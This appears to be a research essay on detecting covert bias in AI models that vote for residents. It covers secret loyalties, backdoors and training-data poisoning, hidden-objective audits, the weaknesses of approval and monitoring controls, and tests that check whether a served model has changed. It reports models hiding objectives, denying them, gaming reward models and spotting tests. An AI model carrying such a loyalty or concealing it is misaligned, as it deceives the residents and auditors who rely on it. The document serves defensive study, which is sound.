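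OpenAI now publishes some comparisons for updates between major releases. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the default model of August 15, 2025 with the version that replaced it on October 3, using new tests that include emotional reliance. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* makes a similar comparison for a 2026 update, with safety tests at the low reasoning settings that most people use. An auditor of AI representatives would want similar comparisons, but of how the models vote rather than of safety problems.

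OpenAI's record on small changes is more mixed. In June 2025, it withdrew an update to o4-mini after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. But on January 10, 2026, it accidentally reduced the amount of thinking GPT-5.2 did on the "Extended" setting, and did not restore the earlier level until February 4. The short note for a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant lists improvements in style and pacing but no known limitations, although OpenAI had promised in 2025 to disclose them.

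OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the most substantial new check. The company takes recent conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. It then searches the replacements for bad behaviour. OpenAI tested the method on 20 kinds of bad behaviour, using about 1.3 million conversations. Its estimates of how often each would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The method would also have revealed one new fault before release, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

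This is nearly the same as the paired test from the housing calculation, in which both versions answer the same questions. Another advantage is that models apparently can't distinguish the replayed conversations from real ones, so a model that behaves well only when tested would have trouble detecting the test.

A half-point shift on one measure could still go undetected. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned the measure, 1.3 million conversations would include only about 130 on it. Supplying the 17,250 pairs that the auditor needed in the earlier example would take a random sample of about 172 million conversations. The company could search its records for conversations about housing, but only if somebody thought to do so, and old conversations may not mention a measure that reached the ballot last week. OpenAI also looks for answers that are bad in themselves, which does not describe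 a yes vote on a housing measure.

Outsiders can run a rougher version of this check. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. That might be accurate enough to reveal a large change in general behaviour, but public chats contain little about how a particular town's representatives vote.

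### Sabotage and subversion

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne discuss testing a finished model among other defences. They divide deliberate attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to detect because it lowers scores on ordinary tests, but subversion can leave every score unchanged.

They list three forms of subversion. The first is a broad ideological bias. The second is a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The third is a sophisticated secret loyalty, where the model works out how to help the beneficiary in each new situation. A covert shift on flats near stations doesn't fit neatly into any of these, because it is a simple bias but so narrow that it would be almost as hard to find as a backdoor.

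Covertly influencing votes also requires little capability from the model. In October 2025, Banerjee argued in *Secretly Loyal AIs* that an attacker would gain nothing by giving Claude Opus 4 a secret loyalty, because the model was not intelligent enough to make use of it, and would wait for a model that could stage a coup or corrupt its successors. That may be right about coups, but AI representatives already cast votes, so a beneficiary who wants to shift half a percent of those votes doesn't need a model that can scheme.

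Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. They also discuss insiders, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents, which have developed goals their makers did not intend. They leave out criminals who want money, since theft and ransomware pay better for less effort. That reasoning is less convincing when AI representatives vote on mergers or building permits, because a firm that owned the land beside Joan's station could make a lot of money from one yes vote.

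### One update from request to release

Most of the proposed controls apply before anyone uses the new version. An ordinary update shows how they work together. Marta, an engineer at the company whose model votes for Joan's town, wants representatives to explain their votes more briefly. She files a request stating that the explanations should get shorter and the votes should stay the same. Banerjee and Aarne want the company to record the intended behaviour of each release, which gives testers something definite to check.

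Marta's team then collects 20,000 example explanations, some written by contractors and the rest by another model. The team keeps a record of where each example came from and when, known as data provenance. For model-written text, the record should identify the model, because a model can pass on its preferences to another model built from the same base, even through text that seems unrelated to them. The team also logs every filter and edit it applies, then stores the finished set so that nobody can alter it undetected.

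Separation of duties means that no person or team controls every stage of a model update. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how small groups could use advanced AI to seize power, suggest that one team could write the model spec, others could turn it into training examples, and another could train the model. They also want several people to review all the code. When the training run ends, the training team computes a checksum of the new weights and saves it in several safe places.

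A third team compares the new version with the old one, and two authorised people must then approve the release. The release software refuses to load the weights until each of them has signed the checksum with their own key. They should come from different teams, and neither should be Marta. The software has to enforce the approval requirement because a written rule is easy to ignore. In May 2025, somebody bypassed xAI's review process.

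Every step goes into a tamper-evident log. In a simple design, each entry contains a checksum of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 40 to hide who supplied the data, the checksum in entry 41 no longer matches, and hiding the mismatch means rewriting every later entry. A person who controls the whole log could rewrite them all, so somebody else needs to keep a copy of the latest checksum.

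After release, the company periodically checks that the weights on its servers still match the approved ones. Banerjee and Aarne would prefer hardware-based checks, which could also help prove to outsiders which model is running.

The system prompt needs the same protection, since changing it can alter a model's behavior without any training. Banerjee recommends that software block any edit that the prompt's designated owners haven't approved, and that safety staff be able to read the prompt and its full history. Banerjee thinks it implausible that anyone could hide a loyalty in the prompt in plain words, because too many colleagues would see it, but the plainly worded line about Musk and Trump in Grok's prompt is a reason to doubt this.

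### How the controls hold up against each attacker

| Who wants the covert shift | How the controls help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One employee | The employee needs a second person's signature and leaves a record | The approvers may not recognise a harmful update |
| An intruder with a stolen account | One account is not enough, and swapped weights fail the checksum | A state could steal a second account or recruit staff |
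| An outsider who plants text in public data | Provenance records help staff trace the text once they know about it | The attack needs nobody's approval |
| AI agents that do development work | People must sign off, and logs record what the agents did | The same model may write the code and review it |
| The company's leaders | More people have to take part or be deceived | Leaders can choose the approvers, change the rules or give a false reason |

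Two-person approval works best against unauthorised changes and is much weaker against an authorised change whose effect nobody understands. Marta's approvers can't check 20,000 examples for a slant on housing, and the examples might look innocent even if they did. If the short, well-written explanations are also the ones that favour building, the model could learn to favour building as well as brevity. The signatures and logs would look the same whether Marta arranged this or never noticed it, but comparing the model's votes before and after the update could reveal the shift.

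Checking the training data is also difficult. Banerjee and Aarne give an example based on Anthropic research in which 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant a simple backdoor. An attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens to get that many past a filter that catches 99.9% of them, but this is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. Real filters also discard a lot of harmless text, which makes the model worse. The example concerns a crude trigger, so the amount of text needed for a political shift may be different.

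Smaller datasets are easier to check. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that monitoring the training data identified planted examples even when they made up a small share of it. The lowest share tested was 3.125%, or one example in 32, which is far easier to find than one in several hundred thousand. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an attack, Phantom Transfer, that got past a model used as a filter, even though the researchers had told the model exactly how the attack worked. Provenance records would still help in such a case, because if an auditor later found a shift, the company could trace which supplier's examples went into the update and retrain without them.

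How well the controls stop an intruder depends on the intruder's budget. Banerjee and Aarne propose three levels of protection. The lowest is meant to withstand about ten skilled people with up to $1 million. The highest, which they think still needs research, is meant to withstand a state operation with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion. A local property developer probably couldn't get past even the lowest level, but a foreign government that cared about a national referendum might.

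Older security rules did not have to consider that copies of one AI model might write the training code, review it and test the result. A flaw in that model can then affect all three steps, and approval from two copies is worth little more than approval from one. Davidson and colleagues therefore want separate human teams to control the different stages, even after AI can do all the work. Those teams would also have to understand what they approve, which gets harder as AI agents do more.

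### When the leaders give the order

The researchers disagree somewhat about who poses the greatest threat. Banerjee and Aarne rank states first and consider insiders a moderate risk, although they single out executives for scrutiny. Davidson and colleagues consider insiders, especially senior executives, the most significant threat. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* names both company leaders and states, partly because leaders have direct access to the systems that train models.

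A chief executive who wanted Joan's representative to support the flats could ask for an update that makes representatives "more constructive about housing", appoint two agreeable approvers and describe the reason as commercially sensitive. None of this would require breaking into the company's systems. Separation of duties would still help, because it would force the executive to involve or deceive several teams, any of which might object. Automation weakens this protection, because an executive who can produce an update with some AI agents instead of 30 employees has almost nobody left who might object.

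Davidson and colleagues want security measures that work even against the most senior people in the company. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* similarly calls for "zero-trust" control of the training pipeline, "including for executives". Zero trust means the system checks every request, whoever makes it. In practice, the chief executive could not personally replace a model's weights or edit its prompt, and the staff authorized to make those changes could not make them alone.

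Someone must also be able to stop the executive from abolishing these rules. Davidson and colleagues point out that company policies are easier to introduce and remove than laws. Contracts fall somewhere in between. A town could refuse to use AI representatives unless the provider agreed to keep old versions and give notice of updates, and the provider could not drop those terms on its own. An independent board with real authority over releases would also help, though much would depend on who appoints its members.

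They argue that a model spec should contain no instructions to subtly influence the people a model talks to without their knowledge, a rule that fits AI representatives particularly well. If a company published this rule, an instruction to tilt housing advice would clearly violate it, and an employee who received that instruction would not have to wonder whether it was an ordinary product decision.

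Determined leaders might remove these safeguards anyway. Davidson and colleagues reply that many people abuse power only when they have an easy opportunity, and that removing a well-justified safeguard has downsides for leaders and gives others a chance to resist. This seems a good argument for keeping the safeguards, but it is weaker for a small covert shift than for a coup. An executive might see a slight tilt on one housing measure as ordinary business and feel little need to remove any safeguards.

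### Auditors and whistleblowers

The main advantage of outside auditors is that they don't work for the chief executive. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the model's internals, the training data, the code and its full edit history, because planting a secret loyalty may require unusual code or data. An auditor of Marta's update could ask why short explanations so often favoured building, which would be hard to discover by questioning the finished model. If a company refuses that much access, Davidson and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an internal team sees everything and outsiders see less. But if the company's leaders are the threat, this compromise gives the most access to people who work for them.

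The choice of auditor depends on who is suspected of benefiting. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the US executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that favours an AI company, but not one that favours the executive branch itself. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing information with officials, independent auditors and legislators from all the major parties. Sharing it this widely would suit a vote on housing, where a governing party may want a particular result.

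Employees may know what a company has left out of the information it shows auditors. As a last resort, Davidson and colleagues call for secure channels for employees to report wrongdoing and for protection against retaliation. In Marta's company, a tester might have found the shift and been ordered to delete the result. With a safe channel, the tester could tell an outside body which log entry to ask for. A good log makes such a report much easier to confirm and protects the company from false reports.

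Separation of duties can make whistleblowing harder. Dividing the work makes it harder for one person to plant a shift, but each employee then sees only a fragment. The data team might never learn how the votes changed, or the testers why somebody chose those examples. Banerjee proposes letting very few people edit the model spec and many people read it. The same rule could apply to logs and test results.

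Davidson and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. This seems unlikely to work for a covert shift, because a request for shorter explanations or friendlier housing advice looks innocent, and the leaders under suspicion control the model that would have to send the alert.

### The price in speed and secrecy

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of these measures would slow companies down, which is largely why companies haven't adopted them. They expect a full record of training, with the weights, data and settings at every step, to take up far too much storage. Dividing the filtering work among teams could produce worse filters. They recommend starting with voluntary federal standards, which might suit a company worried about hackers, but a leader planning a covert shift could decline to follow them.

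Outside review would probably be the slowest step. OpenAI announced changes to GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3 and March 16, 2026, so a two-week audit of the first change would have been out of date before it finished. Emergencies leave even less time for review. OpenAI could not have waited two weeks to stop GPT-4o from encouraging people's impulsive decisions. One solution would be to let staff restore a previously approved version immediately but require two signatures for anything new. The prompt edit that Sunday night would have counted as new, but two people on call could have signed it in minutes.

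Openness also has risks. With more readers, more people could leak trade secrets, and an attacker who knows exactly how a filter works can write text that passes it. Davidson and colleagues add that a court could demand a company's logs and use them against it, so its lawyers may prefer to keep fewer. That legal risk to the company is also one of the better reasons for Joan to want the logs.

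## A blind audit of a model with a hidden objective

Access only helps auditors who can find what someone has hidden. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can do this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model an objective that it would not reveal. Four teams of researchers then audited the model blind, without knowing the objective in advance, and three of them found it.

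The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automated scorers that companies use to rate answers during training. The model had learned of about 50 features that supposedly raised these scores, such as chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places and film recommendations. It added them to its answers whether or not users wanted them.

Each habit looks like a harmless quirk, so the teams had to work out what connected them, which is harder than noticing a single habit. But the quirks appeared in conversations on many subjects, whereas a bias about flats near railway stations would appear in very few.

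### Searching, questioning and looking inside

Searching the training data seems to have mattered most. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, the auditors identified the objective after finding the training data behind it. Auditors can search by meaning as well as by exact words. An auditor who noticed the chocolate could look for texts about AI systems and recipes, and might find an explanation that the model would never give. This depends on the company handing over complete data, and provenance records can help with that. The data must also mention the behaviour. If Marta's 20,000 short explanations happened to favour building, a search for "housing bias" would probably find nothing.

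The model denies having a hidden objective when asked directly, but auditors can also have it write in another voice, either by continuing a conversation as the user or by completing a passage about an AI assistant. In the original audit, the first method revealed something about the scorers' preferences in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) reports these figures and describes a public copy of the model on which both methods essentially failed.

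Even a leak rate of 1.2% is useful, since 100 attempts would produce at least one leak about 70% of the time. But the auditor would have to notice a single strange answer among 99 others and recognise that it mattered. The failure on the copy is more worrying, because it means a method can work on one model and fail on another with the same objective.

Auditors with white-box access can use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many "features", some of which respond to a recognisable subject. In the public copy, one feature was active when the model quoted a country's population, added unnecessary decimals, recommended a film or encouraged people to vote. These habits seem unrelated, so a shared feature is a good clue to a common cause. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and Sheshadri and colleagues were unsure whether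 it would have helped an audit team.

An auditor of Joan's representative would face the same difficulty. A feature for housing would be active during any vote on housing, whether or not the representative was voting honestly. A feature for a particular property developer would be a much better lead if the measure never mentioned the developer. Newer tools may make such leads easier to interpret. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences.

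### Automated auditors

People can attempt a blind audit of a model only once, because afterwards they know its hidden objective, but AI agents can start each attempt without that knowledge. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three such agents.

The first agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. It found the hidden objective from the Marks audit in 13% of attempts. When Anthropic ran many of these agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. That gain is modest for so many agents, because just four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time. The agents probably shared some blind spots, or the pooling step missed some correct answers. Anthropic noticed that individual agents tended to fixate on their early guesses. Anthropic had also used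 this audit while developing the agents, so they might have done worse on an unfamiliar one.

The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has already described. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The two rates come from different tasks, but the gap between them suggests that knowing what to look for helps a lot.

The third agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for worrying behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people then had to read many suspicious transcripts, most of which might be false alarms.

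### A shared set of test models

A single hidden objective is a narrow basis for judging auditors. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, a small-scale secret loyalty. Another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. A third, the most like a covert shift on housing, is scepticism of AI regulation that appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation.

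An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote many texts for the target to complete | 58.0% |
| A helper model that set up many conversations for the target to continue as the user | 53.2% |
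| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that stages test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which alters internal activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

Some extra tools made the agent worse. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. In other cases, a tool produced the right clue and the agent misread it. For instance, Petri's summaries of one model plainly described how it grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

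The right tool could still greatly improve the agent's success rate. On one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with no extra tools, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with the helper model that wrote texts for the target to complete. This is encouraging for detecting a slant on one political subject. But success also depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

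Later work has improved on these rates. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a better form of honesty steering on the easier half of the models, and the agent found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. Haiku 4.5 was also a small model even by 2025 standards, so a current model would probably do better with the same tools.

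However, the test models have large and fairly obvious behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that succeeded on all seven AuditBench models it was tried on. The other six models in the original group of 13 had failed a preliminary check. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than an ordinary model. This is a reasonable way to get a clean test of a new method, but a half-point shift in housing votes would also have failed the check, so high success rates on these models are weak evidence that a method could detect shifts that small.

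Every AuditBench model also has a hidden behavior to find, and an agent is not penalized for nine wrong guesses. A real auditor may be examining an honest model, and would have to investigate each accusation. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models in its test. A person working with an auditing agent correctly identified the three models that sabotaged Anthropic and did not accuse either of the two harmless ones. Five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

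### Two ways in which secret loyalties vary

Unlike the model in the Marks audit, which served no one in particular, a model with a secret loyalty has a beneficiary, which gives auditors something more definite to look for. Kwon and colleagues (May 2026) call the beneficiary the principal and describe secret loyalties along two dimensions. One is how widely the loyalty is active, from a single narrow situation to every conversation. The other is how freely the model chooses its actions, from one fixed response to whatever would help the principal most. The table applies both dimensions to a developer who owns land beside Joan's station.

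| | One fixed action | Freely chosen actions |
|---|---|---|
| Active in few situations | Votes yes on flats near stations | On housing measures, does whatever helps the developer most |
| Active everywhere | Looks for any chance to recommend the developer's homes | Looks for any chance to help the developer, by any means |

The top-left case is the most relevant to AI representatives because it requires so little of the model. It is also the hardest to find by accident. The bottom-right case would require a capable model that understood the developer's interests and could judge when to act. Auditors would have more chances to catch such a model, though its individual actions might have little in common.

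Kwon, in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, suggests looking inside such a model for signs that it is considering actions it does not take. A model that decides it is too risky to help the developer in a particular conversation has still considered helping. This seems promising for the bottom row, but a model that simply votes yes on certain measures may never consider any alternatives.

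Black-box audits were largely ineffective against narrow loyalties in the 2026 experiment where monitoring the training data worked.

### Comparing a suspected beneficiary with others

Kwon and colleagues propose testing how a model behaves when the interests of the most plausible beneficiaries are at stake, and comparing each beneficiary with matched controls, which are similar people or organisations that nobody suspects. If the model treats a suspected beneficiary better than the controls in otherwise identical situations, it may be loyal to that beneficiary.

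Suppose an auditor suspects that a model favours Hill Bakery. The auditor writes 400 requests from schools choosing a bread supplier. Each request includes four bids, and the auditor assigns the names of Hill and three similar bakeries to them at random. Without favouritism, Hill should win about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 8.7. If it wins 130 times, that is nearly 3.5 standard deviations above the expected number, and the quality of the bids cannot explain it.

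The result does not yet show a secret loyalty, because the model may have been trained on good reviews of Hill. Running the same requests on the previous version would show whether the latest update introduced the preference. The auditor should also test a situation where Hill has something to lose, such as a summary of hygiene complaints about all four bakeries. A secretly loyal model that chooses its own actions might judge the bids fairly but play down the complaints.

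In a matched comparison, Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, used 25 kinds of prompt to ask 21 models from seven AI companies about 206 negative news stories involving those companies. Other models judged how favourable each answer was. Some models are more favourable about everything, and some scandals are worse than others, so the study measured whether a company's models were especially favourable to that company after adjusting for differences between models, stories, prompts and judges.

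On the study's scale, a company would score 1 if its models were always entirely favourable about it and entirely unfavourable about the other companies. xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek 0.08, Anthropic 0.05 and OpenAI 0.04. Each of these scores is very unlikely to be due to chance. The study found no evidence of this bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

One of the stories was about Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions. When asked what a user should do about xAI because of this, Grok 4.3 called the habit "a transient reasoning quirk" and recommended no change. Many people might find that answer reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of answers.

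These models may have no secret loyalty in the sense used here, since nobody knows whether anyone gave them the preference deliberately. Finke and Casper suggest that the company might have intended it, that the company might have caused it by accident (for example, by training on its employees' writing), or that the model might have developed it by itself. At all four companies, the newest model was the least partial. That could be real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test. Two of the Claude models wrote in at least 23 answers that they suspected a test.

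Another useful control is to change the identity the model is given in its prompt. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), a version of GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of its answers when the prompt gave its true identity, but in only 10% when the prompt gave a false one. The preference depended on the name in the prompt, not on a fixed opinion of OpenAI. A loyalty to Hill Bakery should not depend on the model's own name. If it survived a change of identity, the auditor could rule out self-preference as an innocent explanation.

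### Are secret loyalties easier to find than other hidden aims?

Banerjee gives five reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than hidden aims that a model develops by accident. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others for AI representatives.

The most persuasive reason is that few beneficiaries are plausible. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority ones, such as heads of hostile states and AI companies, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 if every insider with access to training is included. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* likewise argues that a specific beneficiary gives defenders a place to start. The paired housing test cost $345, so at that rate testing one issue would cost about $8,600 for 25 beneficiaries and about $690,000 for 2,000.

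That price covers only one test per beneficiary, and Kwon points out that checking for loyalty takes tests in many different contexts. The list is also drawn up with coups in mind, so it would not include the owner of a field beside Joan's station. For a known vote, though, an auditor could make a better list from the land register and the campaign's donors, and it might be only a dozen names long. The argument therefore works well for a vote that someone has decided to investigate, but badly for thousands of local votes at once.

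Banerjee's second reason is that different companies' models are unlikely to share a secret loyalty, so comparing them should expose it. Finke and Casper's study supports this, because it used the companies' models as controls for one another. But models without secret loyalties also disagree. Grok and GPT recommended opposite parties in October 2026, and their disagreement alone did not show whether anyone had interfered with either. It would be more suspicious if two models had long agreed on housing and one changed sides after an update.

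Comparison also fails if the same influence reaches several companies, perhaps through a government or a shared supplier of training data. And Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull well ahead, which would leave no other model similar enough to its own for a fair comparison.

A third reason is deterrence. Whoever plants a secret loyalty risks their career and perhaps their freedom, and will struggle to try again if investigators catch them once. Deterrence requires proof of who planted the loyalty, which a model's behaviour rarely provides. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that accidental loyalties could also help conceal deliberate ones. A model that favours its own company's chief executive might have picked this up from its training data, and the chief executive could say so. Banerjee accepts that deterrence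 is weaker against states.

The remaining two reasons are less convincing here. One is that defenders could copy an attacker's method, learn what traces it leaves and look for the same traces elsewhere. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, and the AuditBench results give a reason to agree, since tools that worked on one group of models often failed on models with the same behaviours but different training. The other is that companies could monitor the instructions people give to AI systems doing the training. That might catch a request to plan a coup, but not one that looks as innocent as Marta's.

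If a hidden objective is planted rather than accidental, however, the attacker can prepare for the tests a company is known to use. Auditors could respond by keeping some tests secret and changing them often. That would be easier for an outside body than for the company, whose leaders can ask to see its tests.

### Removing a change without finding it

Theory shows that no feasible amount of testing can find certain hidden changes to a model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes remove the effect of such a change without finding it, provided the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern.

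Suppose, for example, that a model is meant to multiply numbers by 3, using only the numbers from 0 to 9,999 and wrapping round to 0 after 9,999, like the hours on a clock. Somebody has altered it to give wrong answers for 1% of inputs, including 40. A user who wants the answer for 40 should not ask for it directly, but instead pick a random number, say 7,205, and ask the model about 7,205 and about 7,245, which is 40 more. The correct answers, after wrapping round, are 1,615 and 1,735. The difference is 120, which is the correct answer for 40.

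Each of the two questions is equally likely to be any number, so each has a 1% chance of hitting an altered input, and the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. The user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common answer, which makes an error extremely unlikely. The user doesn't need to know whether anyone altered the model, or which inputs they altered.

Joan's vote has no such pattern. Her views on bus fares and cycle lanes do not determine her view on flats, so the representative cannot work out her vote from random questions about other things. A town could loosely borrow the idea by having the model only sort residents' notes into reasons for and against, then using a published rule to weigh those reasons. A doctored model would have less influence, but it could still sort the notes unfairly.

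Further training is a more general way to try to remove a hidden behaviour, but Kwon and colleagues cite research in which such behaviours survived safety training. Going back to an older version of the model works only if that version doesn't have the hidden behaviour.

Because audits may never prove that a model is trustworthy, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control, in which the company monitors what the model does in use and blocks harmful actions. This suits actions that are recognisably bad, such as writing insecure code, but a monitor would have no reason to block a yes vote on flats. Asking Joan to confirm the vote before it counts would be a better control, because nobody would need to know why the model chose it, although Joan would have to read the message.

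## Testing from outside whether a served model has changed

To find out for itself whether the model behind its representatives has changed, Joan's town could borrow methods from research on detecting when a company charges for one model but quietly runs a cheaper one. A test that can distinguish two models can also compare a model's current answers with its answers from a month ago.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The June version of GPT-4 called almost all the numbers composite, though half were prime. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because it no longer worked through the steps. GPT-4 also became less willing to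 answer opinion surveys, a task closer to an AI representative's work than identifying primes.

OpenAI had given the two versions separate names, so the researchers knew that they differed. A change to a service is harder to detect when its name stays the same.

### How a two-sample test works

Gao, Liang and Guestrin treated this as a standard statistical problem in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They compared commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta published, which anyone can download and run. The auditor gives the same prompts to the reference copy and the service, several times each because a model's answers vary, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ and checks whether chance could explain the difference.

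Suppose the prompt is "Pick red or blue", and the auditor asks each side five times. The reference answers red every time, while the service answers red once and blue four times. A simple distance is the difference between the two shares of red answers, here 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. If both sides run the same model, it shouldn't matter which side gave which answer. The auditor therefore shuffles the ten answers into two new groups of five, which can happen in 252 ways.

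| Red answers in the two groups | Distance | Ways to deal the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 120 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.4 | 120 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.8 | 12 |

Of the 252 deals, 12 (4.8%) produce a distance at least as large as the real one. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the auditor reports a difference. The evidence is weak, though. If the reference had picked blue just once, the distance would have been 0.6, and 21% of the deals would have produced a distance at least that large.

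Real tests therefore use several prompts, add up the distances and shuffle the answers to each prompt separately. It is essential to compare only answers to the same prompt. In *Betting against the simulator* (2026), comparing a service's reply with the reference's replies to a random prompt raised a false alarm in every run, while comparing replies to the same prompt raised one in at most 5.3% of runs.

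Gao and colleagues compare two answers position by position and count the matches. If a service runs a different model from the reference, Meta's original weights, then two answers from the same source should match more often than one from each. The test flagged 11 of 31 services, and each audit cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's services failed, and one service's answers differed from the reference's about as much as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model. But that service's answers also looked less varied than the reference's, so unusual settings might explain at least some of the difference. The paper discloses that Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The researchers published their code and data for others to check.

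### Checking which model is running

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for the limits of such tests. When a compressed version of a Llama model answered only 20% of requests in place of the original, the test from Gao and colleagues caught it about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. Simpler methods also failed. Models asked for their names gave only their family and developer, and a system prompt could make them give false answers. Classifiers trained to distinguish a compressed model's writing from the original's were right about half the time. Even with randomness turned off, the services' answers never exactly matched those of the researchers' own copies.

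Honest services also choose their own settings, which can make the same model look like a different one. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by scoring how unlikely each answer is under the reference copy. Changing a setting such as temperature, which controls randomness, tends to shift all the scores in the same direction. The method corrects for that shift, then counts the answers that are still very unlikely. When Mei and colleagues recalibrated the older tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, those tests detected no model changes.

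Substitutes closely related to the original model remain difficult to detect. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, the method caught it at most 7% of the time on long answers, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. This matters because an update usually replaces a model with a close relative. An update also normally affects every answer, which should make it easier to detect, but Mei and colleagues did not test that case.

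Both methods require the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish. For such models, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses answers from the developer's official service as the reference. The test asks the model to pick an option, such as a number or a colour, in five questions repeated 50 times each, because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit costs between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

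| Test | What it had to detect | Queries | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Compressed or watermarked versions of five open models | 250 | 77.4% (median) | Set at 5% |
| Mei and colleagues | Another model answering 10% of requests | 200 | At least 69% in 13 of 16 set-ups | At most 6.9% on 26 honest services |
| Miao and colleagues | Another model answering every request | 250 | Over 99.5% of verdicts correct for the four models studied most closely | Aimed at 5% |
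| *Betting against the simulator* | A service that gives its favourite answers too often | 78 to 130 | Every run, for the best versions of the test | At most 5.3% |

The tests were tried on different changes, so the table is not a ranking. The 99.5% figure is an average over 15 substitutes and one honest service, so the test could still wrongly flag the honest service up to 8% of the time.

The test also often flagged some small changes in settings, even though the model was the same. It flagged larger changes every time for GPT-6 Sol, but never flagged a few of them for Claude Sonnet 5.5 or DeepSeek Flash. These alarms are a nuisance for someone who only wants to know which model is running. They might be useful to Joan's town because they could reveal an edited system prompt, though the test would not catch every edit.

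### Watching one service over time

A town that worries about updates has to repeat the test regularly, so false alarms add up. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 a year.

Before a model writes each token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some services return the highest few. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these probabilities to check services for model changes. They sent the letter "x", asked for one token back and recorded the probabilities. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over many requests. On small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the test from Gao and colleagues.

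The researchers then watched 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, one of them in Grok 4 and none in OpenAI's 19 services. To limit false alarms, they counted only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations above a service's recent average. They had no independent record of updates, so it is unclear how many of the 37 were real or how many changes they missed.

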